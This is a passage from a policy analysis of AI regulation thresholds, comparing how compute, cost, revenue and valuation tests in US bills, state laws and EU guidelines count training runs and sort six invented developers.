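A lab could argue that only cash counts as an amount "paid or incurred". A regulator could reply that shares are a form of payment, and that accountants already value goods a company buys with shares. The regulator has the better argument, but a private lab's shares are hard to value. The market price of the computing bought with them is easier to establish.

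*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* shows that California's vetoed SB 1047 priced a training run at the average market price of cloud computing when the run began, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". The cost is therefore the same whether the chips are rented, discounted, donated or owned. But the developer has some freedom in choosing the price. The run in the table costs $84 million at $3 an hour, which is below SB 1047's $100 million threshold, and $140 million at $5, which is above it. A regulator could remove that freedom by publishing an official price every quarter.

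### Seven accounting rules

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven rules for counting both money and operations:

1. Count everything technical that the developer spends on a project before the final system is ready.
2. Leave out free, openly available resources that already existed.
3. Leave out work that only reduces risks to society and doesn't make the model more capable.
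4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical.
5. Require an itemized report that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and apply the law to a developer that passes either.
7. Update the thresholds and the accounting rules regularly, for instance every three or six months.

The sixth rule addresses a trade-off between spending and computing that labs can exploit. Training data written by a model takes a lot of computing but little money, while data written by people costs a lot and takes no computing. A lab could lower either total by changing the mix. The FRONTIER Act counts a company as a large developer only if it passes both thresholds, so a lab could avoid that status by keeping one total below its threshold.

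The bill also counts staff pay and hardware purchases, which Casper and colleagues leave out. Under their narrower definition, a lab would not have to divide each researcher's time among projects. But that definition would also remove about $100 million a year from SSI's total, by the earlier payroll estimate.

The third rule protects safety work, but labs could abuse it by relabelling ordinary research as safety work. Casper and colleagues would require the developer to justify each exemption in its report. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, would not exempt safety training at all, because such training is often hard to separate from training that improves a model's abilities.

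The EU has been slower to update its compute threshold than Casper and colleagues recommend. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the Commission had not committed by April 2026 to revising the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

### One model, two totals

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that compute thresholds help regulators identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. But a model's compute total depends on the counting rules. Casper and colleagues found that earlier guidance let developers leave out of the count abandoned branches of a project and calculations that chips repeat to save memory.

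The most serious loophole was in guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. It let a developer using distillation leave out the cost of training the "teacher", the stronger model whose outputs the new one learns from. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose widely quoted $6 million budget excludes the training of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that helped to teach it.

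The European Commission published a draft in June 2025 that counted teacher models, and Casper and colleagues supported it. The final version, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), came out a month later and does not count them. It does count the operations a teacher model uses to generate private training data, including data the developer later discards.

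Suppose Larkspur trains a teacher with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens. The teacher generates 20 trillion tokens of private data, using two operations per parameter per token. Larkspur abandons one attempt at a smaller model, then trains another with 100 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens. The table shows the smaller model's compute in units of 10^25 operations.

| Step | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
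|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 0 | 9.6 |
| Writing the data | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Abandoned attempt | 0 | 1.0 |
| Training the final model | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Total | 4.0 | 14.6 |

Both totals exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, but only the second exceeds the American threshold of 10^26. The teacher alone falls just short of the American threshold. Under the Commission's method, Larkspur could therefore own both models without being a frontier developer in the United States. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run and later changes to the model, and doesn't mention teacher models.

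Erben and colleagues would count only the last step here, because a lab can reuse written data to train other models. They do count the compute used to generate data that depends on the current state of the model in training. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Producing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and training on it took only 10^11, so counting only the training would miss 99.8 percent of the operations. Reinforcement learning on language models similarly involves many attempts at a task for each update.

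Even under agreed rules, the compute total is an estimate. The Commission accepts an error of 30 percent. If Thinking Machines Lab reported the earlier estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 operations for Inkling, the true number could be between 0.77 and 1.43 × 10^25, a range that includes the EU threshold of 10^25. Erben and colleagues found that estimates based on chip use and estimates based on a model's size and data differ by a factor of 1.4 on average. They suggest that developers report both and that regulators use the geometric mean.

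### Splitting the work

Affiliate rules prevent the simplest way of lowering a total, which is to split spending between companies. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors evidently want regulators to count $1.2 billion when one owner controls two companies that each spend $600 million on AI in three years, although the bill's wording about direct ownership is loose.

The rules don't cover independent partners. If two independent labs each put $600 million into a joint model and spend nothing else on AI in those three years, both stay below $1 billion. Casper and colleagues would treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, which would bring their combined spending to $1.2 billion. Labs with an informal arrangement might still be counted separately, so a regulator would also have to ask who designed the model and who holds its weights.

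A lab can also build on a model that another company has trained. The FRONTIER Act's count includes "the original training run" without specifying who must have carried it out. If Larkspur added 4 × 10^25 operations to someone else's model of 8 × 10^25, the result would seem to be a frontier model. On the same reading, a startup that lightly adapted a downloaded frontier model might count as a frontier developer, although the size test would exempt it from the heavier duties.

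The EU instead sets its threshold as a proportion of the original training compute. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of that compute. Larkspur could use 9 × 10^24 operations to modify a model trained with 3 × 10^25 without taking on those duties, though the original developer would keep its own. SB 1047 set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million for anyone fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered.

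Casper and colleagues identify another loophole in their own exemption for open resources. A lab could publish a half-trained model, download it again and leave its cost out of the count. They suggest that regulators count anything the lab released in, for example, the six months before the new project began. A lab could still avoid the rule by waiting that long, but the delay would put it at a disadvantage in such a fast-moving field.

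### Who could supply the facts?

| Source | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The lab | Chip logs, model designs, invoices | Anything the lab chooses to leave out |
| Its financial auditor | Whether payments and contracts are genuine | How many operations the chips performed |
| Its cloud provider | The number and type of chips, and hours of use | Work on other clouds or on the lab's own chips |
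| Its investors | Money paid in, budgets, sometimes research plans | Most technical detail |

The lab knows the most about its own compute use and has the strongest reason to report a low figure. A regulator can make underreporting harder by asking for two estimates, one based on chip logs and one on the model's design, because the lab would have to falsify both so that they agree. Erben and colleagues would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a breach. They also suggest checking the estimates against energy use. At 2 kilowatts per chip, the 13,000 GB300s needed to reach 10^26 operations in 90 days would draw about 26 megawatts. That is easy to detect if the lab has a building to itself, but much harder if it shares one.

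An auditor could check spending, but the FRONTIER Act doesn't require it. The Act's yearly audit covers compliance with the safety framework, and its registration form covers owners, offices and contacts. Both apply only to developers already over the threshold, so a lab that counts itself as small neither registers nor has an audit. If it is wrong, the fine for failing to register is $10,000 a day, about what Larkspur spends in four minutes. Breaches of the other duties carry larger fines.

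Cloud providers keep detailed billing records. According to Erben and colleagues, a regulator could use these to work out the largest training run a customer could have carried out, but would need more technical data to prove that the customer trained a model. Some providers also have a financial stake in their customers, which makes them less reliable sources. Google, for example, has both invested in SSI and sold it chips. Verification would be harder still for European officials, because about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe. A more practical option is for the lab to ask its provider for a statement of use and voluntarily give it to the regulator.

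A register of large computing clusters would let a regulator find some labs without their help. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report clusters able to perform 10^20 operations a second. Reaching that threshold takes about 40,000 GB300 chips at full speed, three times as many as Larkspur needs for its 90-day run. A new register would need a lower threshold to include Larkspur.

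Investors usually see a lab's accounts, and Nvidia also knows which chips it has supplied to the labs it backs. But investors gain if a lab avoids costly duties, so a regulator can rely on them more to confirm a figure than to volunteer one. An official can use public funding notices such as Form D to identify which labs to ask.

The EU already has the power to request this information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers. Developers of general-purpose models, whatever their size, must also keep a record of the computing they used, but a lab that has put no model on the EU market has no such record to hand over.

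Regulators would find it hardest to verify that a lab has no undeclared training runs. They can sometimes infer a model's compute from its test scores, but they can't test a model they have never seen. Monitoring built into the chips might help one day, but the technology isn't ready and would need cooperation among governments and manufacturers. Until then, regulators would probably learn of a secret run on a lab's own chips only from an employee, and at a lab with 40 people the employer could easily guess who had talked.

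### The cost to a small lab

The accounting itself should be affordable. Suppose Larkspur assigned one accountant and half an engineer's time, at $300,000 a year for each full-time post, and paid an outside firm $250,000 to check the result. The total of $700,000 would be about 0.06 percent of its annual spending. Erben and colleagues would reduce the work by letting developers skip detailed tracking of activities that together use less than a fifth of the compute.

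Secrecy may be a bigger concern than cost. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that detailed reports could expose sensitive information. An itemized list of what SSI trains, and why, would be very valuable to a competitor or a foreign intelligence service. The FRONTIER Act lets developers restrict safety auditors' note-taking and require them to read documents on the premises, and legislators could allow developers to set the same limits for accounting reports.

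Most labs would not need a precise count. Larkspur spent $1.5 billion in its first two years, so it would pass the bill's spending threshold even if a quarter of that were in dispute, and it could declare itself above the threshold. A lab with spending close to the threshold, such as $950 million, would need the full accounts.

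## How would each test sort the same set of developers?

The size tests would give different results for which developers count as large even if a regulator knew every figure exactly. Applying each test to the same six invented developers shows where the results differ and which clause causes each error.

### Six invented developers

| Developer | Revenue per year | Staff | Valuation | Capital raised | AI spending per year | Largest training run (operations) |
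|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-product lab | None | 50 | $30 billion | $3 billion | $800 million | 5 × 10^25 |
| Low-sales lab | $60 million | 220 | $12 billion | $2 billion | $600 million | 2 × 10^26 |
| Established company | $40 billion | 4,000 | $900 billion | $120 billion | $30 billion | 10^27 |
| Group lab | None of its own; the group has $400 billion | 3,000; the group has 190,000 | None of its own; the group is worth $4 trillion | None | $25 billion | 10^27 |
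| Retailer | $40 billion | 150,000 | $25 billion | $3 billion, all from bonds | $50 million | None |
| Robotics firm | $20 million | 400 | $40 billion | $6 billion | $1.2 billion | 2 × 10^25 |

The no-product lab resembles SSI in the spring of 2025. The established company is somewhat smaller than Anthropic, whose run-rate had reached $47 billion by June 2026, according to the law firm Cravath (2026). The group lab is a separate company that a large technology group owns directly.

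To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that each developer's revenue and spending have been constant for three years, that all AI spending goes on research and development, and that each developer that trains models did its largest training run in the past year. We also assume that a euro is worth $1.15.

Identifying a test's errors requires a right answer to compare against, so suppose testers with full access found that the models of the no-product lab, the low-sales lab, the established company and the group lab can give expert-level help with a biological weapon. The robotics firm's models can't do this, and the retailer only uses other companies' models. The no-product lab reached this level with half as many operations as the American compute threshold because it found better training methods. ARI also raises the possibility of such gains when it calls compute an imperfect proxy.

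### What each test does with them

The valuation test below uses a threshold of $20 billion, and the capital test uses $1 billion in shares and loans combined over the past five years. "Caught" means the developer gets the heavier duties or, under the EU definition, isn't an SME. "Missed" is a false negative and "wrongly caught" is a false positive. The clause that causes the error follows the colon.

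| Test | No-product lab | Low-sales lab | Established company | Group lab | Retailer | Robotics firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State revenue rule | Missed: compute and revenue | Missed: revenue | Caught | Caught | Spared | Spared |
| EU SME definition | Missed: turnover "or" balance sheet | Caught | Caught | Caught | Wrongly caught: staff | Wrongly caught: staff |
| Valuation over $20 billion | Caught | Missed: threshold | Caught | Missed: no price of its own | Wrongly caught: no compute test | Wrongly caught: no compute test |
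| Capital over $1 billion | Caught | Caught | Caught | Missed: no funding rounds | Wrongly caught: loans count | Wrongly caught: no compute test |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier | Missed: compute and revenue | Caught | Caught | Caught, if the group's revenue counts | Spared | Spared |
| Anthropic's proposal | Missed: revenue and spending | Missed: revenue and spending | Caught | Caught | Spared | Wrongly caught: spending, with a low compute threshold |
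| ARI's proposal | Missed: compute | Caught | Caught | Caught | Spared | Spared |

The valuation test makes four errors here and ARI's makes one. The cases are invented to illustrate how the tests work, so these totals don't indicate how often either test would err in practice. For example, if the robotics firm's largest run had used 9 × 10^24 operations, Anthropic's proposal would not have covered the firm and would have made two errors instead of three.

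The no-product lab falls outside every test that a legislature has passed or that the table's proposals contain, but for different reasons. ARI's test excludes it only because its training run was too small. The lab meets Anthropic's compute threshold but falls $200 million a year short of the proposal's spending threshold. The state rule and the FRONTIER Act would exclude it from their heavier tiers even if their compute thresholds were ten times lower, because it has no sales. Only the valuation and capital tests cover it, and they also cover the retailer.

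The low-sales lab has trained a model well above 10^26 operations, so it is a frontier developer under the three states' laws and is subject to their lighter duties. The FRONTIER Act would impose the heavier duties, because the lab has $180 million in revenue and $1.8 billion in AI spending over the bill's three-year window.

New York's original act would have covered this lab too. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the act defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. At the prices used earlier, a run of 2 × 10^26 operations costs between about $170 million and $370 million.

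Under EU law, the low-sales lab barely counts as large. Its $60 million in sales is about €52 million at the assumed exchange rate, slightly above the €50 million sales limit for SMEs in the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 6 May 2003* (2003). If the euro rose to $1.20, the same sales would be worth exactly €50 million and the lab could qualify as an SME. At the assumed rate, it still gets some relief as a small mid-cap, as does the robotics firm.

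These EU errors matter less than they appear to in the table. A company that is "caught" loses only the SME benefits, and being large does not subject the retailer to duties for frontier models. The AI Act's duties for models have no size test, so they would apply to the no-product lab if it put its model on the EU market.

The group lab shows whether a law takes the owner into account. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the group's $400 billion counts toward the lab's total revenue. The FRONTIER Act's affiliate clause, read literally, would leave the lab with no revenue and outside the large tier, despite $75 billion of AI spending in three years. Anthropic's scope clause doesn't mention affiliates, but the lab's own spending is enough to bring it within scope.

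Any test that starts with training easily excludes the retailer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies which only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers in New York. In California, the retailer could probably also adapt another company's frontier model to answer customers' questions without becoming a frontier developer. The statute's definition requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing to pass the threshold, and a light adaptation uses very little.

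Without a compute test, the retailer counts as large because it once sold $3 billion of bonds, perhaps to build warehouses. Many large companies borrow a billion dollars or more for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Changing one figure at a time

The no-product lab is close to several thresholds, so it is useful for checking how sensitive the tests are to changes in its figures. In each row of the table below, only the listed figures change. The higher spending applies only to the latest year, so the lab's spending over three years totals $2.7 billion, which is still less than it has raised.

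| Change to the no-product lab | State revenue rule | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Spending from $800 million to $1.1 billion | Not covered | Not covered | Heavier duties | Not covered |
| Revenue from zero to $51 million | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Training compute from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 | Lighter duties | Lighter duties | Not covered | Heavier duties |
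| Revenue and compute together | Lighter duties | Heavier duties | Not covered | Heavier duties |
| All three together | Lighter duties | Heavier duties | Heavier duties | Heavier duties |

The lab stays above the valuation and capital thresholds in every row, and it remains an SME throughout.

Raising the lab's spending changes its result only under Anthropic's proposal, where it already passes the compute threshold and the extra $300 million takes it past $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act also has a $1 billion spending threshold, but the lab would have passed it after 15 months at $800 million a year. Its lack of sales and the size of its training run keep it out of the bill's large tier.

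The first $51 million in revenue changes none of the results. It satisfies the FRONTIER Act's revenue condition, but the lab is still below the compute threshold. In Europe, $51 million is about €44 million, still within the SME limit. On a literal reading, though, the revenue raises the maximum fine for banned uses of AI from zero to 7 percent of turnover, or about €3.1 million.

Training compute has the widest effect. At 2 × 10^26 operations, the lab becomes a frontier developer under the state laws and the FRONTIER Act. ARI's proposal gives it the full set of duties because a run of that size costs more than $100 million. The result under Anthropic's test doesn't change because the lab was already above 10^25 operations.

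Once the training run has passed 10^26, the same $51 million in revenue, which could come from a single contract, moves the lab into the FRONTIER Act's large tier. Officials would recalculate the total on the first of each month, so the lab would move up at the start of the month after it recorded the revenue. Under the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives, it would then have 90 days, or until a year after enactment if that came later, to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. If the lab sold nothing else, the revenue would drop out of the 36-month window three years later and the lab would return to the lighter duties, however capable its models had become.

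The state result is much harder to change. With its training run at 2 × 10^26, the lab would need more than $500 million in revenue in one calendar year, nearly ten times the amount that moves it up a tier under the bill.

If the robotics firm's training run used 2 × 10^26 operations instead of 2 × 10^25, the definition in ARI's summary would wrongly cover the firm, because it defines a frontier model by operations alone. California's law also requires the model to be a "foundation model", meaning one trained on broad data, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A model that only controls robot arms might not qualify. If it did, the firm would have the lighter duties in California because its revenue is only $20 million. The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same definition, but a qualifying model would put the firm in the large tier there, given its three-year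 totals of $60 million in revenue and $3.6 billion in AI spending.

### What "and", "or" and a compute gate do

Leaving out affiliates and time periods, the four American tests have these forms:

State laws: compute **and** revenue

FRONTIER Act: compute **and** revenue **and** spending

Anthropic: compute **and** (revenue **or** spending)

ARI: compute **and** training spending

Adding a condition with "and" can only reduce the set of developers a test covers, while adding one with "or" can only expand it. The revenue change had no effect by itself because a lab that fails two conditions joined by "and" must meet both before the test covers it. If "or" joined them, meeting one would be enough.

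If the FRONTIER Act joined revenue and spending with "or", the no-product lab would enter the large tier as soon as it began a run above 10^26, without selling anything. Nothing would change for the other five developers, except that the group lab would be covered on its own spending even if a court read the affiliate clause literally. If Anthropic's proposal used "and" instead of "or", it would rightly spare the robotics firm, whose revenue is far below $500 million, but wrongly miss the group lab, which has no AI revenue of its own.

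A compute gate is a compute threshold that a developer must pass before any financial test applies. It removes the retailer from every test, but its effect on the other developers depends on where legislators set it. The table adds different gates to a test that covers any developer with $1 billion in capital or $500 million in revenue, counting affiliates.

| Compute gate | Missed | Wrongly caught |
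|---|---|---|
| None | None | Retailer, robotics firm |
| 10^25 | None | Robotics firm |
| 3 × 10^25 | None | None |
| 10^26 | No-product lab | None |

A gate at 3 × 10^25 sorts all six correctly, but that is no reason to write it into a law. It works only because the invented robotics firm falls just below it and the invented no-product lab just above. If their training runs were swapped, putting the lab at 2 × 10^25 and the robotics firm at 5 × 10^25, no gate could sort both correctly, because any threshold low enough to catch the lab would also catch the robotics firm. For the same reason, the robotics firm's correct result at 10^26 in the main table is partly luck.

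The state laws add a revenue condition to a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Among these six developers, that condition exempts only the low-sales lab.

ARI's proposals show how much the choice of gate matters. In a May 2026 letter to President Trump, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) suggested reviewing either developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past 12 months or frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual AI revenue. ARI set no minimum number of operations and argued that dollar thresholds capture frontier investment better than compute thresholds alone. Three months later, its blueprint dropped the revenue alternative and required both $100 million in training costs and 10^26 operations.

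The no-product lab can't meet the August test with a run of 5 × 10^25, but it might have met the May test. At the earlier prices, that run would cost between about $40 million and $95 million, which is below the $100 million threshold. If the test also counted experiments and failed runs, as it would under the accounting rules that Casper and colleagues propose, a lab spending $800 million a year would almost certainly exceed the threshold.
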